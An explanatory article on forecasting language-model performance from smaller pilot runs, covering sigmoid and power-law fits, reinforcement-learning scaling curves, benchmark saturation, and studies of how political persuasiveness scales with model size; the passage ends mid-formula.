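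Fitting a logistic curve doesn't make a forecast accurate if all the pilot models sit on the curve's flat lower end. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Delphi, a set of open models trained at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the models stay at the noise level until about 10^22 operations, and the largest scores 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the models with up to 10^20 operations gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding every model up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

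According to a caption in the same study, the standard curve overshoots when fitted to only the three smallest models. If the caption is correct, near-zero scores can make the forecast either too high or too low, which is plausible because a curve fitted to such scores mostly fits noise.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' remedy is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. In one version they show the model a worked solution with a random share of the words hidden, and in another only the first part of the solution. In a third, a stronger model influences each word of the answer. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted one sigmoid to all the scores, with a weighted sum of log compute and hint level as input. A hint counts as a certain amount of extra compute, and setting the hint level to zero gives the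 forecast for the original test.

Using the third kind of hint and only models with up to 10^20 operations, they forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs worked solutions, and it assumes that hints substitute for compute at the same rate beyond the pilots. The study's main examples leave out families in which every model already scored above zero on the original test, and those scores provide more information for fitting an ordinary sigmoid.

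Without hints, the pil models' compute has to be closer to the target's. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecasts pass rates, the share of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. It found the forecasts useful when the largest pilot had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth for success within 10,000 attempts.

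### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasters predict benchmark scores in two steps rather than fitting them directly to compute. They first forecast the larger model's loss, then convert it into accuracy using a second curve fitted to the pilots. They do this because loss changes smoothly even while accuracy is stuck near zero. Krajewski and colleagues note that Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, with the probability the model gave to the correct answer as the intermediate measure instead of its loss on general text.

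The second step can magnify an error from the first. Suppose accuracy follows a logistic curve in loss, with 50% at a loss of 1.85:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(10·(L − 1.85)))

A small error in the loss changes the predicted accuracy, p, by about 10 · p · (1 − p) times as much. An error of 1% in the loss, or 0.0185 nats, therefore moves the forecast by 4.6 points when accuracy is 50%, but by less than one point when it is 95%. A loss forecast that is good enough for a benchmark where accuracy is near 100% can be useless for one in the steep part of its curve.

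A bend in the loss trend causes a much larger error. The log-log line through two Chinchilla-formula pilots predicted a loss of 1.70 at ten billion parameters instead of 1.85. On the curve above, a loss of 1.70 corresponds to an accuracy of 82%, and 1.85 corresponds to 50%. The accuracy forecast is therefore 32 points too high, even though the second step, converting loss to accuracy, contains no error.

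The second step also introduces errors. The larger model will have a lower loss than any pilot, so the forecaster must extrapolate the second curve as well as the first. If the pilots score close to chance, the forecaster can learn little from them about the loss at which accuracy starts to climb. These errors help explain why the two-step method did worse than a direct fit in Krajewski and colleagues' comparison.

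### How often is the second step a straight line?

The best-known criticism of such forecasts, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), re-analyses data from the study by Gadre and colleagues, whose loss forecasts held up well. Lourie and colleagues plotted performance on each of the study's 46 benchmark tasks against validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. They checked whether the relationship became a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential.

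It did so for 18 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 fell into five groups. On some tasks larger models did worse, and on others performance rose and then fell, or the reverse. Some tasks improved too noisily to extrapolate, and some showed no trend. In the last group, called "breakthrough" tasks, performance stayed low and then climbed roughly along a sigmoid.

Lourie and colleagues judged the fits by the shape of each plot, without a numerical threshold, so another analyst might count a few tasks differently. More importantly, the 39% measures how often a straight line works, and there is no reason to expect a bounded score to follow one throughout. The breakthrough tasks may be quite regular, since a sigmoid fits them, but they are hard to forecast from smaller models, for the reason the Delphi models illustrate. The tasks on which larger models did worse are a more serious problem, because no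 curve that only rises can describe them.

The choice of validation text also changed the results. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains far more code than C4, so its models reach a low loss on code without a matching gain in everyday language. They then score lower than C4 models with the same loss on code.

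Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that also appear in DataDecide, a project by Magnusson and colleagues, using 200 of its saved models. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in the first study, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences, but followed a clean trend in DataDecide. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in DataDecide, because the DataDecide models covered a narrower range of losses. The researchers excluded SIQA, one of the ten tasks, from their analysis because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers for it.

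Some of the irregularity, then, comes from how researchers test their models. Knowing this doesn't help forecasters much, because they usually work with an existing benchmark and its software and see only the resulting plot.

### Averages and fixed training data

Gadre and colleagues had called scaling reliable based on the same 46 tasks, and both descriptions can be right because their claim was about averages. As Krajewski and colleagues summarise it, the logarithm of the average error is close to a straight line against validation loss. In the average, tasks that improve early partly offset tasks that improve late. OpenAI similarly forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. A forecast of the average is useful for comparing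 training recipes, but much less useful for predicting whether a model will manage one particular task.

Krajewski and colleagues make a stronger reply, because they forecast individual benchmarks. Their main results use one data mixture, one training recipe and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. When they let that ratio vary, using separate terms for model size and data, their accuracy forecasts for held-out models were still within 1.8 points on average. But when they fitted accuracy to compute, they used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. This is sensible, since scores near chance are mostly noise, but it removes the part of the curve where forecasts fail worst. It also means that a developer whose pilot models all score at chance can't use this method.

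Lourie, the first author of the 39% study, takes a more hopeful position in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), written with Cho and colleagues. The paper relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their size, design or training settings differ. Lourie and colleagues checked this on a few easy benchmarks, with two transformer designs that place a stabilising layer in different positions, and all the models fell on a common trend. The earlier reversals between C4 and RedPajama don't contradict this, because those models trained on different data.

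But the 2026 study presents the stable link between loss and ability as a way to choose the better of two designs, even where nobody can predict what a given loss will bring. Predicting the loss itself also remains uncertain. The researchers fitted loss curves to independent samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely, so they diverged when extended. Tuning mattered even more. The researchers couldn't recover a reliable law with 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and they got an accurate one only with 256.

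*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly describes benchmark trends in the literature as noisy in general but often simple under controlled training. It adds that later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can shift the model's scores substantially without changing its pretraining compute, which complicates any forecast based on that compute.

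### Sigmoid curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of that later training. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training increases the likelihood of the kinds of attempts that succeed. The pass rate, or share of problems solved, rises with compute, and developers would like to extrapolate it as they do loss.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on this question. They describe the pass rate R after compute C with a sigmoid:

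R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. On a logarithmic compute axis, the formula gives the logistic curve again, stretched to run from R₀ to A.

The study's largest test was a 100,000-GPU-hour training run of a model with eight billion parameters, measured by its pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems left out of training. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the erratic first 1,500, gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000.

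The fitted B for the eight-billion-parameter model was 1.70. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes only a 13-fold increase in compute. The logistic curve in the opening example needs eleven tenfold increases to go from a score of 10% to 90%. A semi-log line drawn through the middle of a reinforcement-learning run can therefore give badly wrong predictions within a single tenfold increase in compute.

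Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law that approaches a ceiling, R = A − D / C^B. Fitted to the same range, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The power law gave the right value only when they restricted the fit to late stretches of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. The two formulas are nearly the same at high compute, so the power law fails mostly because it doesn't match the early part of the run.

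This is good evidence for the sigmoid, with some reservations. The forecasts went only two to three times beyond the fitted compute. All the points on each curve come from one run, so chance variation in that run could affect the whole curve, although three repeated runs at a smaller scale gave ceilings within 0.015 of their typical value. The search for the sigmoid's ceiling also considered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could not have returned the 1.0 that discredited the power law. The fitted ceiling was well inside those limits, however, so they probably didn't affect the result much.

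The ceiling depends on the training recipe as much as on the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and larger batches of problems had the same effect. Someone who compared these options after a short run and extended the line that was ahead would have picked the option with the lower ceiling. The mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used.

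### Two curves that agree until the forecast

Other researchers use a straight semi-log line for reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared this line with Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

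Within the fitted range, the curves fit the data almost equally well. Across five benchmarks and two runs, their R² values never differed by more than 0.04, and the line had the higher value in three of the ten cases. The next table shows why such a close match is little help in judging the forecast. It uses the published constants for the scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, in the run with coding problems. The fitted range ended at roughly 4,000 GPU-hours.

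| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Semi-log line |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 80,000 | 47% | 73% |

The sigmoid predicted this run correctly. Scores levelled off on several benchmarks, and the line overestimated them by a growing margin, but the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line. The researchers could not tell from the first 200 steps which curve would better predict later scores. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics, and the average over benchmarks was smoother than the individual scores.

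Cheng and colleagues don't treat the fitted ceiling as a limit on what the model can reach, partly for a theoretical reason. They assume that reinforcement learning shifts probability towards solution strategies that work, and prove that both curves then approximate the score over a limited stretch of training. The constant A makes the approximation close over that stretch, but it needn't equal the score at which the model would finally settle.

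The fits themselves give another reason to doubt that the ceilings are real limits on the model's ability. For the mathematics-only run, the ceiling came out at 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed, on both MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the midpoint of that curve was more than a million GPU-hours away. For the run with coding problems, the LiveCodeBench ceiling was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps, a choice that couldn't change a real limit.

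*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same view with experiments on chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to one billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs ended before the scores flattened, so they judged the ceiling impossible to identify and fitted a semi-log line as a local description. Its slope grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A slope measured on a briefly pretrained model would therefore underestimate the gains for one pretrained longer. They saw the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

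A straight line that fits part of a training run may not fit all of it. In Craftax, a survival game that researchers use to test game-playing agents, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single straight line fit the best results at each compute budget throughout training.

### When the test runs out

A score can stop rising because the model has stopped improving, or because the test has few questions left for it to get right. MATH-500 is close to the second case. Before any reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model solved 489 of the 500 problems in at least one of 1,024 attempts. With a single attempt, it scored 87.1% after training on mathematics and 88.1% after training on mathematics and code. Adding code made a larger difference on AIME 2024, where the corresponding scores were 33.5% and 44.4%, so MATH-500 alone would be a poor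 measure of how much the coding problems helped.

The logistic curve explains only part of this difference, since equal progress adds fewer points near the top. Measured in log-odds, the gain on AIME 2024 is about five times the gain on MATH-500. The remaining MATH-500 problems may be unusually hard for this model, or the marking may reject some correct answers. In either case, a forecaster who saw only the MATH-500 scores would wrongly conclude that the model's mathematical ability had flattened.

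A model can also get a full score without having the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same untrained model got every question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, although it was right only 37% of the time with one attempt. The questions have four answer choices, so someone guessing at random would get 99% of them right at least once within 16 attempts. That is fewer attempts than the Qwen model needed to reach 99%, so the benchmark no longer measures scientific knowledge when many attempts are allowed.

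Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a trend. Reinforcement learning on mathematics doubled the model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024, from 16% to 33%, while the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25. Before training, those two problems had produced only four correct answers in total, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The single-attempt gain is much larger, but it shows that the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, not that it could solve new ones.

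Khatri and colleagues saw another kind of plateau when they trained with small batches. Scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. The benchmark scores could still have risen, and larger batches avoided the stagnation, so the plateau came from the training recipe rather than a limit of the tests or the model.

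## Political persuasion and model size

Political persuasiveness can't be scored against an answer key, so researchers have to show a model's arguments to people and see whether their opinions change. This makes every point on the scaling curve expensive and noisy. The forecast matters to governments because, if persuasiveness keeps rising with model size, the few organisations that can train the largest models could gain unusual influence over voters. If it levels off, size is a poor guide to that risk.

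### One message at a time

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this question. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited 25,982 American adults online and chose ten policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Each of 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, 720 in all. The smallest had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are unknown and which the researchers assumed to have 300 billion parameters each. The other 22 were open models, which the researchers gave the same instruction training so that differences in later training wouldn't obscure the effect of size.

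Three-quarters of the participants read one message written by a model, 5% read one written by a human, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the average answer among readers minus the average among people who read nothing. The researchers picked issues on which opinions were fairly moderate, so the ends of the scale shouldn't have limited the effect.

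The average effect was 5.77 points. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the researchers fitted a semi-log line with a slope of 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). The slope varied between issues, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points per tenfold increase, so a forecast for one issue is much less certain than a forecast for the average.

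### A straight line or a plateau

In the 2024 preprint of this work, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, the researchers inferred both "sharply diminishing returns" and a possible "imminent ceiling". The semi-log line supports only diminishing returns, because each extra parameter adds less than the one before but the line never levels off. It predicts that a model ten times larger than the largest in the study would exceed that model's persuasive effect by half the study's average effect.

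A plateau is a stronger claim, and it needs evidence that the line bends. Adding squared and cubic terms didn't significantly improve the planned fit. For the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared five curves, this time fitting them directly to individual participants' answers. The table gives each curve's score on two criteria relative to the best curve (lower is better) and its average error in predicting a model left out of the fit.

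| Curve | AIC | BIC | Error on left-out models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Semi-log line | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve is S-shaped and has a ceiling. It scores clearly better than the line on AIC, the Akaike criterion without the small-sample correction. The two score almost the same on the Bayesian criterion, BIC, because its penalty for an extra constant is about ten points in a sample this large, compared with two for AIC. Their errors on left-out models are also very close, but that test provides little evidence about larger models. The two largest models have the same assumed size, so when one is left out, the other stays in the fit, and neither curve is tested on a model larger than those it was fitted to.

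The forecasts differ much more than the fits. The log-logistic curve gives a model with 3 trillion parameters a gain of less than one point over a 300-billion-parameter model, and one with 30 trillion a gain of 1.25 points. The planned line gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. A power law gives perhaps as much as 5 points, which is oddly lower than the line's 5.8, since a rising power law gets steeper on semi-log axes. The power-law and straight-line fits probably weighted the models differently. Half the people who read a model's message read one written by one of the four largest models, so these models count heavily in a fit to individual answers.

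Hackenburg and colleagues favour the log-logistic curve and think that single messages "may soon reach an effective ceiling", though they call the comparison exploratory. They point out that the difference between one point and five could matter a great deal in an election. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, went further in its summary, suggesting that governments may need to worry less about model size than about targeting, repetition and dialogue. The curves fit the data too similarly to support much confidence in that advice.

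The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Any flattening beyond 72 billion parameters depends on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, because no other model in the study was larger than that. If these two have 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest for GPT-4, the S-shaped curves gain further support, because the same persuasive effect would then belong to a larger model. But the study counts active parameters, so a total that included idle experts would overstate the size of a mixture-of-experts model. The developers had also trained these two models in their own ways. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this training made the models less persuasive, since both readily wrote the messages, but a model's willingness to write a message is weak evidence of how persuasive the message is.

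The data show that larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but that the gain per added parameter shrank as models grew. They don't establish whether the gain per tenfold increase in parameters has also begun to shrink.

### Does writing on topic explain the gains?

The researchers also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They scored every message from 0 to 3 for what they call task completion, with one point each for being legible, being on the assigned topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models averaging 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two largest already scored a perfect 3. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't significantly predict persuasion.

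When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. If larger models persuade better only because they more often write a usable message, then increasing the size of a model that always writes one would not make it more persuasive.

The adjustment can't establish this, because task completion itself grows with size, so removing its contribution also removes part of the effect of size. The result concerns only any effect of size that remains, which is hard to estimate from 24 models whose sizes and task completion scores rise together. "Not significant" may mean only that the estimate is imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues add that task completion might merely accompany some other skill they didn't measure.

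Suppose every usable message shifts opinion by 6 points and every other message has no effect. A model that writes usable messages half the time has an average effect of 3 points, rising to 6 if it always does, after which making it larger adds nothing. Now suppose usable messages also improve by one point with each tenfold increase in model size. That would add 1.6 points between 7 and 300 billion parameters. In the study, the effects of models of the same size varied with a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, and chance variation among a model's 30 messages adds another 0.6, before counting differences between participants. The researchers could easily have missed such an improvement, yet it would add two points over the next hundredfold increase in size.

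The score also has a low ceiling. It measures whether a message argues for the right side but not how well it argues, so a model with a perfect 3 may still have room to improve. A better test would compare only models that already score 3 to see whether the larger ones persuade more, but it would need many more large models than this study had.

### From messages to conversations

A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, followed in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The study plotted its results against training compute, which was partly estimated for the commercial models.

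Across the 17 models used to study scale, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. A flexible curve didn't predict models left out of the fit significantly better than a semi-log line. For open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the slope was 1.83 points. The table lists the ten such models in the first experiment and counts people who dropped out as unpersuaded.

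| Model | Relative compute | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 23 | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 47 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 | 5.0 |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | 107 | 7.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 180 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 875 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 5,100 | 8.5 |

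A line fitted to the first five rows rises by 2.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a line fitted to the last five rises by 1.5. The smaller slope may reflect scatter rather than flattening, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen used almost the same compute but their effects differ by more than two points. The last five rows also mix two model families.

Among models that commercial developers had trained for conversation, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in training may have hidden the effect of size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, which corresponds to about 160 times as much compute on the pooled line.

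Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make models more persuasive without enlarging them. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to a base effect of 7.3 for two Llama models, and made the 8-billion-parameter one at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Both methods led models to make more factual claims, and often less accurate ones.

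The researchers forecast from these results that ten times the compute of the current largest models would add 1.6 points to a base of 10.6, and a hundred times would add 3.2. The University of Oxford (2025) summarised the results as showing that size is not the main driver of persuasion. That is fair for the next tenfold increase, but over the whole range in the table the effect rose by 7.3 points, far more than either method added.

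### Whether the earlier forecast held

The message study's slope is measured per tenfold increase in parameters, while the second study's is measured per tenfold increase in compute. Across the models in the table, parameters grew 810-fold and compute grew about 5,100-fold, because the largest models also trained on more text. A slope of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponds to about 2.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. This is well inside the message study's interval of 1.5 to 4.3, so the second study's result is consistent with the earlier semi-log line and provides no evidence of a plateau.

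But it doesn't refute a plateau for single messages, because a long conversation may give a larger model more chances to use its knowledge. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were about 3 and 3.6 points more persuasive than messages the same models had written. (In a smaller American study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message.)

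Those written messages provide the closest thing to a direct check. GPT-4o's messages shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and GPT-4.5's shifted it by 6.9. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5.5 times as much training compute. If its training text and parameter count grew in proportion, the earlier line predicts a gain of about 1.1 points, and the log-logistic curve predicts a smaller one. The measured gain of 0.8 points is too uncertain to show which prediction is better, because the standard error of the GPT-4o figure alone is about 0.6 points and the two experiments used different issues.

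### Newer models in 2026

More recent experiments cover newer models but don't measure how persuasiveness changes with model size. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) reported a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and how well they persuade. But later training can raise a model's capability without changing its size, so capability doesn't measure size.

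*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. These figures count people who switched to supporting the policy, so they aren't comparable with the shifts reported above, which are on a 0–100 scale. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 18.8.

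Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier experiment in a similar setting found no significant difference between persuasion by a model and persuasion by humans, so progress over time is plausible. But the newer models differ in training as well as scale, and their developers don't publish the models' sizes, so we can't tell from this result whether the curve of persuasiveness against model size has bent.

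They also reused the instruction to focus on facts word for word and found no overall benefit. Averaged over two issues, the instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's. A forecaster therefore can't simply add the earlier gain from prompting to a prediction for a new model.

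## Making a forecast when the trend may bend

A forecaster who suspects a bend can still make a useful forecast by fitting several curves, testing them on held-out runs and reporting the range of their predictions. That range is often wide, especially for predictions of how much compute a given loss will require.

### One data set, three curves

Before fitting anything, the forecaster has to fix the measure and the model family. For loss, this means using one test text, one tokenizer and one way of counting compute. The models should share a design and a ratio of tokens to parameters, with training settings tuned at each size. The range of pilot models matters too. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) choose the range of compute in advance because very large models give a different fitted law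 from small ones. They also reduce the compute needed for pilots by training every model briefly, predicting how its loss will continue to fall, and training only the promising ones further. This saved up to 98.7% of the compute needed to train them all in full.

Suppose a forecaster trains seven compute-optimal models with 10^18 to 10^21 operations, each using about 3.2 times as much compute as the last. Their losses are 3.56, 3.23, 3.00, 2.80, 2.59, 2.46 and 2.34. These numbers come from the Chinchilla formula, with changes of up to 0.02 nats to imitate variation between runs, so we know the correct forecasts are 2.14 at 10^22 operations and 2.01 at 10^23.

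The forecaster sets aside the two largest models and fits three curves to the other five: a log-log line, a power law with a floor, and a log-log line with a squared term. After checking the predictions for the two held-out models, they refit each curve to all seven losses and extend it. In the table, a negative error means the predicted loss was too low.

| Curve | Error at 3.2 × 10^20 | Error at 10^21 | Forecast at 10^22 | Forecast at 10^23 |
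|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −2.9% | −5.6% | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| Power law with a floor | −0.5% | −0.8% | 2.15 | 2.02 |
| Line with a squared term | −0.8% | −1.4% | 2.17 | 2.07 |

With x for compute in units of 10^18 operations, the first two refitted curves are

line: L = 3.48 · x^(−0.061)

floor: L = 1.74 + 1.82 · x^(−0.160)

The straight line fails the held-out test, and its error grows with distance. The other two curves pass and nearly agree at 10^22. They differ more at 10^23, and the curve with the squared term turns upward shortly before 10^24, so the forecaster shouldn't extend it past that point.

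The held-out test covered a tenfold extrapolation, from 10^20 to 10^21. The forecast for 10^22 is also a tenfold extrapolation, so the test is a fair guide to its accuracy. The forecast for 10^23 is a hundredfold extrapolation, which the forecaster has not tested.

### How the interval widens

For a straight line, the standard error of the predicted logarithm has a simple formula:

standard error = s · √(1 + 1/n + (u − ū)² / V)

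Here n is the number of pilots, u is the logarithm of the planned scale, ū is the average log scale of the pilots, and V is the sum of the squared differences between each pilot's log scale and ū. The scatter around the line, s, is found by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − 2 and taking the square root. The 1 under the root allows for chance variation in the new run, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further u is from ū.

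In the example, s is 0.0168, or about 1.7% of the loss. With seven pilots, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way.

| Compute | Standard error | 95% interval from the line | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.020 | 2.18 to 2.42 | 2.33 |
| 10^22 | 0.024 | 1.88 to 2.12 | 2.14 |
| 10^23 | 0.029 | 1.61 to 1.87 | 2.01 |

The interval widens from about 5% either way at the largest pilot to 7% at 100 times its compute, but the true loss still falls outside it at both forecast scales. The formula for the interval treats the line as straight, so it covers only the uncertainty in the height and slope fitted to the pilots, not a change in slope beyond them. Repeating the pilots would therefore narrow the interval without improving the forecast.

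Schram and colleagues use surrogate models that also give upper and lower limits for a fitted law, but that law is a straight line on log-log axes.

Adding a floor removes most of the error in the example, but the seven losses don't determine the floor well. Any floor from 1.40 to 1.90 gives a curve that typically misses the pilots' losses by less than 0.02 nats.

| Assumed floor | Forecast at 10^22 | Forecast at 10^23 | Compute for a loss of 2.00 |
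|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 3 × 10^22 |
| 1.74 (best fit) | 2.15 | 2.02 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1.90 | 2.19 | 2.09 | 3 × 10^24 |

A reasonable forecast for the loss at 10^22 would be about 2.15, with a range at least as wide as 2.09 to 2.19. At 10^23 it would be about 2.02, with a range at least as wide as 1.92 to 2.09. Each range contains the true loss, but neither accounts for a possible break in the trend beyond the pilots.

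### Averaging over many shapes

Bayesian methods turn such a collection of curves into one forecast. They start with a prior, which states how plausible each curve is before anyone sees the data. They then give more weight to the curves that fit the pilots well and combine all the curves' predictions. If the plausible curves diverge beyond the pilots, the forecast's interval widens.

A common version draws many sets of constants for a single formula, with the probability of drawing each set proportional to its weight. This accounts for uncertainty about the floor and the exponent but not about the formula. If pilot models of increasing size all perform about the same, they could be near their floor, or they could have not yet begun to improve. A formula that allows only the first explanation will give a confident forecast of no further progress.

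*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes uncertainty about the curve's shape in the prior. The researchers generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, using the formulas M3 and M4 as building blocks. Some curves fell smoothly, some had one to three breaks, and some fell, rose and fell again. The researchers added noise, hid the later part of each curve, and trained a small transformer to predict it. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of possible values. Given real pilot results, it produces a full distribution in one step, without anyone choosing a formula or a number of breaks.

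The table shows its typical errors in log loss or log error on four groups of real curves, alongside those of the ordinary best fits of M4 and the broken curve.

| Curves | M4 | Broken curve | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 from image classification | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 44 from language tasks and small language models | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 from larger language models | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
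| 16 with double descent | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The network was also better calibrated than the other Bayesian methods in three of the four groups, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The exception was image classification, where the Bayesian version of M4 had a slightly smaller calibration error. M4 also gave better forecasts than the network for translation, where the curves are simple. Lee and colleagues suspect that the more complicated shapes in the prior made the network's forecasts worse there.

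These are good results, but the network's forecasts depend on its prior. Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by hand until the artificial curves looked like real ones from various fields, so the network may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of curve. More importantly, when an artificial curve fell throughout, they always hid only part of its last segment, so the network never had to predict an unseen break in a falling curve. They did this deliberately, because almost anything could happen after such a break, and allowing for it would make the intervals too wide to be useful. In one double-descent example, the network was given only the first falling stretch and did not predict the rise that followed.

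A developer deciding whether to pay for a large run may still need to allow for the trend flattening beyond the pilot runs. They can add a scenario with a flatter slope in that range and state that its probability is a judgement.

### What a small miss costs in compute

A forecaster can convert a miss in loss into a miss in compute. For a power law with a floor, the factor by which compute must grow to reduce the loss from L to a target T is

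((L − E) / (T − E))^(1/α)

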